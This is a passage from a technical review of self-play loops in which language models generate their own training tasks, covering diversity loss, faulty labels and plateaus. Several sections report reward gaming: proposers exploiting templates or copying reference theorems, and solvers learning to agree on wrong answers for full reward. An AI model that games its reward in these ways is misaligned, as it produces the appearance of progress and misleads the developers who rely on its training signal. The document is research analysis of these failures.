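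R-Diverse fills each gap separately. To detect questions that need the same skill, a second language model translates each question into a short Python solution with neutral variable names, and another network turns that code into a list of numbers. The chickens and the cars then look nearly identical. To prevent recycling, R-Diverse keeps these lists for all earlier questions that were suitable for training and subtracts a penalty for similarity to them:

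penalty = ½ max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ max(0, average similarity − 0.25).

If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.45 to past questions on average, the penalty is 0.3. The question's total reward is then at most 0.2, because the difficulty reward can't exceed 0.5. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set so that it doesn't forget how to answer them.

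With these changes, Qwen3-4B's average rose in every iteration and reached 52.6 after the fifth. The average was 49.6 without the memory of past questions and 50.5 without the comparison of skills, so either remedy alone seems to have prevented most of R-Zero's fall. Li and colleagues also tested their solvers on questions from each iteration, with answers supplied by GPT-4o. The questions became harder overall, but on those from the fifth iteration the final solver scored 50.5%, compared with 39% for the untrained model.

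The R-Diverse experiment makes a convincing case that repetition contributed to the decline, but it was short. Each iteration has 5 updates for the proposer and 15 for the solver, so five iterations total about 100 updates, too few to show whether its gains would eventually stop. R-Diverse also uses two extra models to measure similarity, so the model no longer learns entirely from itself.

### Stagnation can begin in the second iteration

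Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found problems even earlier. They ran a close variant of R-Zero on the same two sizes of Qwen3 and tracked the proposer's questions. Between the first and second iterations, the average share of agreeing answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. The loop trains the solver only on questions with a share between 0.3 and 0.7, so most new questions had become too easy to be used for training.

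Measures of meaning and of learnable information stopped changing at about the same time. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout the run, so checking only those would have missed the change. By the fifth iteration, only 510 of the larger proposer's roughly 8,000 questions (6.4%) were in the right range of difficulty. When GPT-4.1-mini answered these 510 independently, its answers matched the proposer's on only 163. The loop had generated about 50 questions for each one that was both suitable and apparently correct.

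The researchers blame a difference between language and games. In chess, the rules decide whether a move is legal and who has won, so a player has to play well to stay hard to beat. No such rules establish that a mathematics question is hard, so a proposer can settle on a few templates that happen to earn reward. To prevent this, the researchers use vocabulary dropout, which blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, except for a few words and symbols needed for formatting. A phrasing the proposer favours may therefore be unavailable in some batches.

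This raised the larger model's average over six benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. Blocking 15% raised the smaller model's average from 38.3 to 39.3, while blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. The figures come from three runs of each version.

The ordinary loop did not collapse in this study. After five iterations, the smaller model was still well above its untrained average of 30.1, and the larger was slightly above its untrained 38.9. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, the smaller model lost nearly all of its gain and the larger one kept most of it. The two teams used different benchmarks, and Dineen and colleagues trained the solver to match the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority's. The sharp fall to 42.9 may therefore depend on details of the set-up, although neither version of the loop lastingly improved both models.

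Questions from a stagnant curriculum can still substantially improve a model that has not already spent several iterations practising similar ones. Dineen and colleagues took the larger proposer's final questions, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh copy of the smaller model on them. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with questions from the ordinary loop, whose curriculum had stagnated, and to 41.3 with questions from the loop that used vocabulary dropout.

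### Filtering the problems mattered more than the reward

Variety is of little use if the problems are faulty. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a loop based on Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts what a Python program will print. The paper separated which problems enter training from how the loop rewards the model for working on them, two things that other studies often change together.

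The filter admits a program only if it executes and prints the same output on two runs. Without the filter, any proposal in a readable format can enter. The solver's reward can depend on the true output or on agreement among its attempts. With agreement, an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts gets a reward of 12/16. The proposer's reward rises with the solver's failure rate, which can be measured against the true output or the output the proposer gives. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The last column is for a much simpler programming language, made up for the experiment, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

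| Filter | Reference for the proposer's reward | Basis of the solver's reward | Python score | Simple-language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
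| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the solver learned in every run with filtering and collapsed in every run without it, whichever reward was used. Without filtering, when the reward depended on agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer in all 16 attempts, even when that answer was wrong. Within about 200 updates, it was earning nearly full reward with almost no correct answers. When the reward depended on the true output, the training pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so a fixed "true" answer was no longer a reliable measure of correctness.

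Expressions in the simple language can't have ambiguous outputs, and there a reward based on the true output kept the solver near its starting score even without a filter. The filter seems to matter in Python because it guarantees that each problem has one definite answer. It does this by running code, so the successful runs with an agreement reward still relied on an outside check. R-Zero has no equivalent check for questions in ordinary language.

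Pu and colleagues also deliberately admitted some faulty programs to a loop in which neither reward used the true output. Admitting 5% of the faulty programs barely changed the test score, which fell from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. The score was 0.651 with 20% admitted and 0.004 with 40%. A loop's test score can therefore stay almost the same while its training signal is already getting worse.

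Without a filter, a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this surprising result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer with access to the true output writes clean, clear programs, and that a solver learns to agree with itself fastest on such programs, whether or not its answers are right.

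The paradox deserves some caution because it concerns the speed of collapse in Python, where both runs ended near zero. In the simple language, the run whose proposer had access to the truth finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The explanation is also incomplete, because the same pair of rewards was stable in the filtered runs, which contained only clean programs. The safer conclusion is that giving the proposer access to the truth doesn't protect a solver that has no access to it.

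Sound answers prevented the collapse but didn't keep useful new problems coming, and even the best filtered run stopped improving. It learned quickly for about 160 updates while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly on stored problems until about update 440. Late in a filtered run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals entered training, which Pu and colleagues attribute mainly to the requirement that problems suit the solver's level.

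### Four kinds of failure

These studies describe four main problems: the tasks become less varied, some labels are wrong, the proposer learns to exploit its reward, and the tasks are too easy or too hard. Earlier open-ended systems had a similar, though not identical, version of each problem.

The loss of variety in generated questions resembles the plateau of the original POET, and the remedies are similar too. POET also checked new courses against an archive, and Enhanced POET's novelty measure ignored how a course was built, much as R-Diverse's measure ignores how a question is worded. But the original POET's encoding could represent few new courses, whereas R-Zero's proposer could still have written many other questions, though its reward had made it unlikely to do so. Blocking random words could therefore restore some variety, while POET needed a new way to generate terrain.

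Open-endedness research offers less precedent for the problem of wrong labels. PLR often misjudged which levels were worth practising, but the agent still received the correct reward on whatever level it played, so a bad estimate mostly wasted time. In R-Zero, a wrong majority answer teaches the solver a mistake, and the solver then votes on the next iteration's answers. OMNI-EPIC is closer to this case because the results of its success checks often differed from human judgments, but the language model that wrote those checks did not train on the results. It is also unclear how much damage wrong labels do by themselves. In every version that Dineen and colleagues ran, the share of correct answers fell to between 32% and 39%, but the solvers still scored higher than before training.

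PAIRED is the best comparison for a gamed proposer reward. Its adversary sometimes earned reward with simple racing tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, but these were still real tracks, and an impossible maze earned nothing. Under R-Zero's reward, a question with no answer can earn as much as a good hard one. Such questions may be less common than this suggests. GPT-4.1-mini judged about 90% of the final questions in the right range of difficulty to be well posed in Dineen and colleagues' ordinary loop, and 76% to 79% with vocabulary dropout. In both cases, most of the faults were wrong answers to reasonable questions. Pu and colleagues mention a system called Self-Guided Self-Play, which uses a third role to discourage a proposer from gaming its reward.

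Difficulty was also a problem in *Boulderdash*, where the setting got stuck near the easy end. But Justesen and colleagues' program could make a harder level by changing a number, whereas a language model has to generate a harder question and, in Dineen and colleagues' version, also answer it correctly. Using a larger proposer barely helped. A 4-billion-parameter solver scored 38.8 with an 8-billion-parameter proposer and 38.3 with one its own size. Agreement is also a poor measure of difficulty once training has rewarded the solver for agreeing, because a question can look easy while the solver still gets it wrong.

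The four problems can make one another worse. For example, harder questions lead to more wrong labels, and a proposer that has found a rewarding template has an incentive to repeat it. None of these experiments varied all four separately, so the evidence doesn't show which would limit a well-designed loop first.

### How long did the loops keep improving?

Unlike the loops that declined, the one in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving after five iterations. It used self-generated training problems for a model that reads images as well as text, and generated the images too. The 8-billion-parameter solver's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three iterations and to 56.6% after five.

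| Loop | Length | Scores outside training | How growth ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | More than 200 updates | Rose for all model sizes | The smallest model levelled off on tests like its training tasks; larger ones were still improving after 200 updates |
| R-Zero, in Li and colleagues' run | About 100 updates | Rose for three iterations, then fell | By itself |
| R-Diverse | About 100 updates | Rose in all five iterations | The experimenters stopped |
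| Filtered Python loop | Up to 700 updates | Rose, then levelled off after about update 440 | By itself |
| MM-Zero | Five iterations | Still rising at the fifth | The experimenters stopped |

The evidence from held-out tests is stronger here than for POET or Voyager, because most of these studies used standard benchmarks that the proposer did not help write. The loops did worst at supplying new learnable problems. In the ordinary version of R-Zero, most new questions were soon too easy or too similar to old ones, and the filtered Python loop eventually rejected nearly everything its proposer wrote.

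Methods described as using "zero data" still depend on human input. People chose Python and the three kinds of task in Absolute Zero, and they trained the base models on human writing. R-Diverse kept R-Zero's instruction to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. That instruction stays the same however good the solver becomes, so only the reward pushes the proposer towards harder problems.

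## What makes the gains last longer?

R-Zero's proposer could earn reward with any question the solver answered inconsistently, even if the question had no other use. Several systems from 2026 tie the proposer to something outside the loop, such as a list of unsolved theorems, a collection of documents or a live environment. Some kept improving for much longer than the earlier loops. To judge whether they overcame the plateau, we need to know how the runs ended and how much people had to supply.

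### Easier theorems on the way to hard ones

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how many of 3,323 mathematical theorems a model could eventually learn to prove through self-play. The theorems range from school to undergraduate level and are written in Lean, a formal language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The solver therefore can't earn reward for a wrong answer just because it gives that answer repeatedly. The researchers left out theorems that existing programs could prove easily and any that they could identify as false.

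Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already had a lot of training in Lean. One copy is the solver, one is the proposer and one is a guide that rates the proposer's work. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier.
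2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide rates each invented theorem for its relevance to the target and for its simplicity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's rating.

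If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the difficulty part of the reward is 1 − s. It drops to zero if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The guide's rating is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains assumptions that the proof doesn't need. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole rating zero. The proposer's reward is the difficulty part multiplied by the rating.

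If the proposer writes a clean, useful theorem with a relevance of 4 and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the difficulty score is 0.75 and the reward is 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. A second theorem claims that at least one of six unrelated statements is true, and the solver proves it in one of eight attempts. Its difficulty score is higher, at 0.875, but its rating is zero because it is too convoluted.

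Without the guide, the proposer drifted towards this kind of theorem. After about four million attempts, it began to produce many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but over 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length, and the extra training problems did not help the solver prove more targets. Chen and Li (2026) study the same drift mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They represent theorems as a graph that connects those with similar meanings, and propose a measure of diversity that a proposer could increase.

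### SGS still has a ceiling

The main SGS run went through the target theorems more than 230 times and produced more than six billion tokens, far more than the short runs of R-Zero and R-Diverse. Bailey and colleagues also trained the same model on the target theorems alone, using the best of three reinforcement learning methods they had tuned. This plain version proved 1,977 of the 3,323 targets in four million attempts. SGS proved almost 10% of the remaining 1,346 within eight million attempts. SGS had twice as many attempts, but it passed the estimated limit of plain reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds.

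After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had also proved more targets than a version with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts per target. This comparison gives the small model an advantage, because it had tried every target eight times per round and trained on its successes.

To estimate where the runs were heading, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

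R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the estimated ceiling. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how quickly it approaches A. As C grows, C_mid/C shrinks towards zero and R(C) approaches A.

For SGS, the estimated ceiling, A, is 67.1%. If the estimate is right, the model would eventually prove about 2,230 targets but never the remaining 1,090 or so. Without the guide, the ceiling is 65.5%. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for plain reinforcement learning is 7% below that of SGS.

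The fit is not evidence that a ceiling exists, because every curve of this form has one. A test would have to compare it with a curve that keeps rising, as Dolson and colleagues recommend, though a share of a fixed list can't exceed 100% in any case. Some of the remaining targets may also be false, since the final check for false theorems relied on a language model's judgment. The estimate of A is fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, but the difference between the versions with and without the guide is not much larger, at 1.6 points. SGS had solved more targets than the version without the guide at every stage of training, which is better evidence that the guide helps.

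Showing the proposer the targets seems to have mattered more. When the proposer had neither the targets nor a guide, it wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver proved no more targets than it did with plain reinforcement learning. When the proposer saw the targets but had no guide, the solver did substantially better. An untrained proposer that saw the targets also helped, until the solver had mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer wrote.

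Training the solver with a different algorithm, CISPO, removed all the benefit of self-play. The solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never, and the proposer had almost no reward to learn from. As in Kinetix, the training algorithm could end progress even when the method for choosing tasks stayed the same.

SGS therefore extends progress, but towards a goal that people set. The researchers also wrote the guide's instructions, adjusting the wording after reading generated theorems and looking for flaws. The guide did not learn during the run, but they expect it would have to in order to help with the hardest problems, since the most useful intermediate theorems will change as the solver improves. The targets were also training problems, so the curve doesn't show whether the model improved on theorems outside the list.

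*CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same 3,323 theorems to test another way of rewarding a proposer. It compares how the solver's parameters would change from training on an invented theorem and from training on a reference theorem the solver has already proved. The closer the two changes are in direction, the higher the reward. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 target theorems, compared with 2,010 when the reward depended only on difficulty. With the new reward, the solver reached 2,010 using 40% less computation. Each result comes from a single run, so the 21-theorem advantage means little. The method appears to have made learning faster without greatly increasing the number of theorems the solver could prove.

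The proposer in *CompassPlay* also found a shortcut, which was to copy the reference theorem it could see and change the names. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, and the researchers had to add a penalty for similarity.

### Finding new material in documents

Most subjects have no list of formal targets. SPICE, a 2025 system, gives the proposer ordinary documents instead. One model plays both roles, and the proposer writes reasoning questions based on passages from a large text collection. A model that works only from its own knowledge can't easily write a question that goes beyond it, but a document can supply facts it lacks. Changing the documents from one question to the next also makes it harder for the proposer to settle on a few templates.

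*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole environments. One language model alternates between the roles of designer and agent. The designer reads a passage and writes a Python program that starts a game or puzzle, responds to each of the agent's actions and calculates the reward. For example, a program might choose a secret five-letter word, give the agent six guesses and report after each guess which letters are correct. An environment can therefore require the agent to gather information over several turns, whereas each R-Zero task was a single question to answer.

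The designer also writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may describe a useful strategy but must not reveal the exact answer. The agent then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference estimates the regret:

regret = average return with the hint − average return without it.

PAIRED needed a second agent to estimate regret, but here the same agent with a hint replaces it. If the agent succeeds without the hint, the hint adds nothing and regret is close to zero. Regret is also close to zero if the agent fails even with the hint, which suggests that the environment is impossible or much too hard. A large difference between the agent's results with and without the hint suggests that it could succeed but hasn't yet worked out how.

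In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% comes from a difficulty target, which pays the full amount if the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its games without the hint, and less the further the win rate is from that range. One environment in the paper involves audio, and the agent's average return in it rises from 0.30 without the hint to 0.65 with it. The regret is therefore 0.35. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that returns equal win rates, that regret needs no rescaling, and that the difficulty reward falls steadily to zero at win rates of 0 and 1. The difficulty reward is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, and the designer earns

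0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.59.

The table applies the same assumptions to another environment from the paper, which involves a fiber, and to three invented ones.

| Environment | Return without hint | Return with hint | Regret | Difficulty reward | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Audio | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Medium difficulty, useful hint | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.76 |
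| Guess a coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Already mastered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fiber environment has the highest regret but gets a lower reward than the audio one, because the agent never succeeds in it without help. The actual difficulty target uses the win rate over four rounds of training, so an environment the agent learns in that time would get a higher reward. The coin flip shows a weakness of the combination, because it would get no reward from regret alone but gets a high one from the difficulty target, as it does from p(1−p).

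The hints were also less reliable for smaller models. Liu and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The regret estimate stayed positive for the largest model but was negative for long periods for the other two, because hints sometimes misled the agent. Both smaller models still improved, but the difficulty target must have provided most of the designer's signal during those periods, because SPADE treats negative regret as zero.

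### What kept SPADE going

SPADE trained each model for 400 steps, with 24 environments per step and a new set every four steps. The designer drew on 15,000 documents about mathematics and science, and on a memory of earlier environments with high regret. The table gives the results for the largest model, averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. The figures for each version of SPADE and for the GPT-5.5 pool are from the point in training when that run's average was highest.

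| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed environments written by the same model | 51.4 |
| The hand-built RLVE environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5, using documents | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE with two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the memory or training for the designer | 40.5 |

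None of the benchmarks appeared in training, which makes the result better evidence of general improvement than SGS's results on its list of targets. But the gains were uneven. Four of the eight benchmarks, all drawn from REASONING GYM's generated problems, account for about 82% of the total improvement. The model gained 5.4 points on hard science questions and 4.1 on programming, but only about one point on each of two mathematics competitions.

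Documents made the environments much more varied. Liu and colleagues estimated that about 68 of every hundred environments were effectively distinct with documents, compared with about 4 without them. At one point, the version without documents generated the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Its scores peaked around step 111 and then fell. Liu and colleagues cite similar findings by Ivison (2026), whose proposer generated only a few near-identical programs without documents and learned to exploit explicit rewards for diversity.

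Variety was not enough, however. When the researchers removed the memory and the designer's training but kept the documents, diversity was 0.70, slightly higher than in the full system, yet the model ended up almost ten points worse than before training. The designer apparently needs to learn which environments are useful, or at least to remember which ones were. This experiment removed both, so we can't tell which matters more.

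The fixed pool of environments written by GPT-5.5 improved the model at first, but scores peaked near step 175 and then declined. Liu and colleagues take the difference from SPADE as evidence that environments need to adapt to the agent. That is plausible, since fixed environments written by the same model as in SPADE also did poorly. But the GPT-5.5 experiment also changed the model that wrote the environments and removed the memory, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

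When the designer's reward instead depended on how far the agent's return in an environment differed from its recent average for that skill, the final score was 55.9. SPADE's own reward scored 2.4 points higher, but it also included the difficulty target, so the hints may not account for the whole difference.

The full system kept supplying useful environments. Late in the run, roughly a third of them were ones where the agent won between 20% and 80% of its games, a larger share than at the start. The designer also learned to reveal less. The share of its physics environments that stated the relevant formula at the beginning fell from 25% early in the run to 5% by the end, and the agent responded by testing ideas and gathering evidence before calculating. The tasks probably did get harder, although rewarding the designer for the value of its hints also encourages it to move information from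 the task into the hint.

SPADE also worked for tool use, where the agent calls simulated software functions over several turns. The 30-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks rose from 62.0 to 75.9, from 49.0 to 54.7 and from 49.0 to 52.6. The largest gain came on the benchmark whose tasks most resembled the generated environments.

Full SPADE remained strong late in its 400 steps, while the weaker versions peaked early, so the combination postponed the decline. The run was too short to show more than that. If each environment used one document, the designer used at most 2,400 of the 15,000 available, and the experiment did not test what would happen once the documents became familiar.

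Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't produce environments more complex than its underlying model can write, that people designed the training algorithm, and that nobody has proved the hint-based reward leads to the best curriculum. They add that fixed benchmarks don't measure open-ended growth. People also chose the six skills, and the version with only two lost more than half of the gain, so part of SPADE's variety came from a list written in advance.

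### Letting the proposer explore first

A proposer can also get new material by acting in an environment before it sets a task there. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a household simulation, a science simulation or a set of simulated apps, then chooses a task and carries it out. The program saves the resulting state of the environment. The solver starts from the same place and succeeds if it reaches the saved state. Every accepted task is therefore possible, and the verifier doesn't need another model to grade the result.

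The proposer can also save intermediate states as checkpoints. If the task is to move an object from one room to another, finding the object might be one checkpoint and picking it up another. A solver that doesn't finish the task still gets partial reward for the checkpoints it reached.

These partial rewards can provide a signal in what *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the dead zone, where every attempt fails. A solver with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of failing eight times in a row. If each failed attempt is equally likely to reach zero, one or two checkpoints, the chance that all eight failures earn the same reward is 3 × (1/3)⁸, or about 0.05%.

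On AppWorld, the benchmark with simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.67% of tasks after training without any human-written ones, compared with 62.65% after training on human-written tasks. This is a strong result, because AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing their data. Generated tasks came close to human ones in an existing environment, but a final score doesn't measure how long the solver would continue to improve. The proposer can only discover what the human-built apps and simulations already allow.

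### More games, but a fixed collection

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create more two-player games. It starts with three templates, based on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The code for rewards and hidden information stays fixed, and the model fills in the rules. A different model then programs the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This catches programs that run but implement the wrong game. PlayTrain needed people to find such programs.

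The system produced 26 new games, with hundreds of variants. A 4-billion-parameter model first learned from a larger model's games and then played against itself. Its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 in the first stage and to 64.9 in the second. Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, and self-play added only 2.4 points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model needed more recorded play or more kinds of game. With the amount of play held constant, its average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, scores improved up to about 1,000 recordings and then stayed flat. Similarly, in the RLVE experiments, new kinds of problem helped more than new instances. GameSmith enlarges the collection, but it writes all the games before training, so it doesn't provide new kinds once the model has learned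 from the existing ones.

### A growing pool and a flat score

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) gives the clearest example of tasks continuing to arrive after improvement has slowed. Each task is a specification of what a program must do. The solver writes the program and enough supporting information for a checker called Verus to prove that it meets the specification. New specifications join the pool only if they differ from earlier ones and the solver has solved them at least once. The proposer earns reward when exactly one of eight attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 8p(1−p)⁷, which is highest when p is one in eight.

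The method needed considerable preparation. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved only 0.4% of the main benchmark. Yang first trained it on 68 basic specifications with worked examples from larger models, then on verified answers collected in earlier rounds of self-play, which raised its score to 26.6%. The full loop raised it to 81.5%. The proposer started from the benchmark's own specifications, so the 81.5% isn't a held-out result. In a separate run that started only from the main benchmark's specifications, the model scored 36.2% and 17.2% on two other benchmarks.

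Training the proposer helped in these experiments, though each was run only once. With that training switched off, progress levelled off by step 300, and the score at step 499 was 14.4 points below the full system's. Another run, which differed in several settings, reached 51.3% at step 400 and then collapsed to 12%.

The main run did not collapse, but its score plateaued between 80.5% and 82.0% from step 1,999 to step 2,499, even though the proposer was still producing valid specifications and the pool was still growing. The proposer's outputs had become much less varied by then, which Yang suggests may have contributed to the plateau. The proposer in this run also worked from the original specifications, so it did not build on its own discoveries.

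Yang proves that, unless possible specifications run out, the pool will keep growing as long as the chance of finding a new, acceptable one never falls below some fixed positive value. The proof covers only the number of tasks and doesn't guarantee that the solver will learn more from them. The main run shows that the pool's growth and the solver's learning can differ widely.

### Postponed or removed?

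| System | What came from outside the loop | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| SGS | 3,323 target theorems, Lean and the guide's instructions | Postponed, with an estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| SPADE | 15,000 documents, six skills and a Python interpreter | Postponed for at least most of a 400-step run |
| Explorer-Zero | Existing simulations and apps | Unclear, because final scores don't show a trend |
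| GameSmith | Three game templates and a larger model to imitate | Not removed, because the collection is fixed |
| ANCORA | Starting specifications, Verus and examples from larger models | Postponed, then progress levelled off |

These systems differ in how easily people could extend their outside source. Adding documents to SPADE would be easy, but SGS would need new theorems that are worth proving and likely to be true, and Explorer-Zero would need another environment. A useful test would be to replace the source after scores level off. If progress resumed with new documents or targets but not with further training on the old ones, the outside source was probably limiting progress. If it did not resume, the model or its training algorithm would be a more likely cause of the plateau.

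## Can generated tasks be an unlimited source of progress for language models?

ANCORA's score stopped rising while its pool of tasks was still growing. Most of the other loops ended too early to show whether their scores would also have stopped rising. Longer runs may settle the question, but for now the arguments on both sides rely partly on theory and partly on developers' reports about their own training.

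### The case for an unlimited supply

In 2019 Jeff Clune, one of POET's developers, proposed AI-generating algorithms. These would search for better network architectures, learning methods and learning environments, so researchers wouldn't have to design each part of an intelligent system by hand. Hughes and colleagues later made a related case for language models, provided that the models get new data or outside checks.

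Applied to generated tasks, the optimistic argument has three premises:

1. A program can describe any environment that a computer can simulate, so the design space has no edge.
2. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a model can set problems that it can't yet solve.
3. A model that has learned from its own tasks can write better ones, so the supply improves along with the learner.

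### What code can express and what a model writes

The first premise is true of programming languages, which aren't limited by fixed parameters as a maze generator is. But a particular model may write only a narrow range of the programs a language allows. SPADE's designer, for example, repeated itself heavily when it had no documents to draw on. If a model draws 99% of its environments from 50 familiar kinds, a run of 2,400 environments will include only about 24 from outside those kinds, and some of those won't work.

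*Agent-World* (2026) shows that a model may need a lot of help to generate tasks. The project took themes for environments from real sources, including published specifications of software tools, and had agents search the web for data to fill each environment's database. A single automatic pass often produced a small, simply structured database. The collection covers more than 2,000 narrow categories, but much of that variety came from themes that already existed.

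It is also hard to tell when variety has run out. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey of agent environments that methods for checking correctness are well established, but methods for measuring diversity, complexity and realism need much more research. A developer can therefore confirm that 10,000 generated environments run properly without knowing whether they teach more than the first 1,000 did.

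### Setting problems the author can't solve

The second premise has better support. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its own model to build environments for agents that work with software tools. The model works through these steps:

1. It collects data on a subject, such as hotels and restaurants, and stores the data in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for looking things up in that database.
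3. It proposes a simple task, together with one program that solves the task and another that checks the solution. The solving program may use only the tools and can't read the database directly.
4. It corrects the two programs until the solution passes the check.
5. It makes the task harder, updates both programs and adds tools if necessary.

One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's spending limits depend on the price of that night's hotel. If each city had 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions, there would be more than 10¹⁸ itineraries for any three cities, but checking one takes a few dozen comparisons.

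DeepSeek tested 50 of these tasks on several models. The model that had written them solved 12% on the first attempt, compared with 34% to 62% for three leading models from other companies. A model can evidently write sound tasks that it usually fails. Training on the generated tasks alone substantially improved scores on three outside benchmarks of tool use, while training only on programming and web search did not.

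These tasks were still within the model's reach, because DeepSeek kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 1% has a 63% chance of passing this filter, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance. The model can make a trip harder to plan by adding conditions, but beyond some point this resembles asking for longer lists to sort. Results on outside benchmarks show that the model learned something general from the tasks, but not how many further rounds of added difficulty would have the same effect.

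*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains the same asymmetry with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes. If a problem is too much harder to solve than to set, its answer looks like noise to the solver. Easy checking therefore guarantees a supply of hard problems, but doesn't ensure that they are at the right level for the solver.

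### Does a better solver become a better author?

Models have become better at creating training tasks. In 2025 the leading models struggled to build RLVE's environments unaided. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that by September 2026 DeepSeek's models were producing training environments in batches, and that DeepSeek was training them specifically to write tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness. DeepSeek still describes this ability as "far from perfect".

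For progress to continue without limit, the gains from each round also must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first round of a loop adds 5 points to a model's ability and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed 25 points, however long the loop runs. If every round adds as much as the last, there is no ceiling. R-Zero's gains were much smaller after the first iteration.

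That is only one early system, but other experiments also show little sign of compounding. In the study of vocabulary dropout, a larger proposer barely helped the solver, and a fixed set of environments written by the much stronger GPT-5.5 improved SPADE's agent only for a while. A better task writer helps, but no experiment described so far shows gains in task writing and gains in ability reinforcing each other at a steady rate.

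### The case against: a closed loop adds no information

The pessimistic argument starts from a theorem that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply to a model that writes its own training data. Let X be the ability the model is meant to acquire and Mₜ the model after t rounds. The mutual information I(Mₜ; X) measures how much knowing the model reduces our uncertainty about X.

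In each round the model produces data and then trains on it. If neither step uses any other source of information about X, the data can contain nothing about X that the model didn't already contain. Training can't add anything either, because it only combines the model with that data. Therefore

I(Mₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Mₜ; X).

The result follows from the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory which says that processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. The result holds for any way of writing tasks and any training algorithm that meets the condition.

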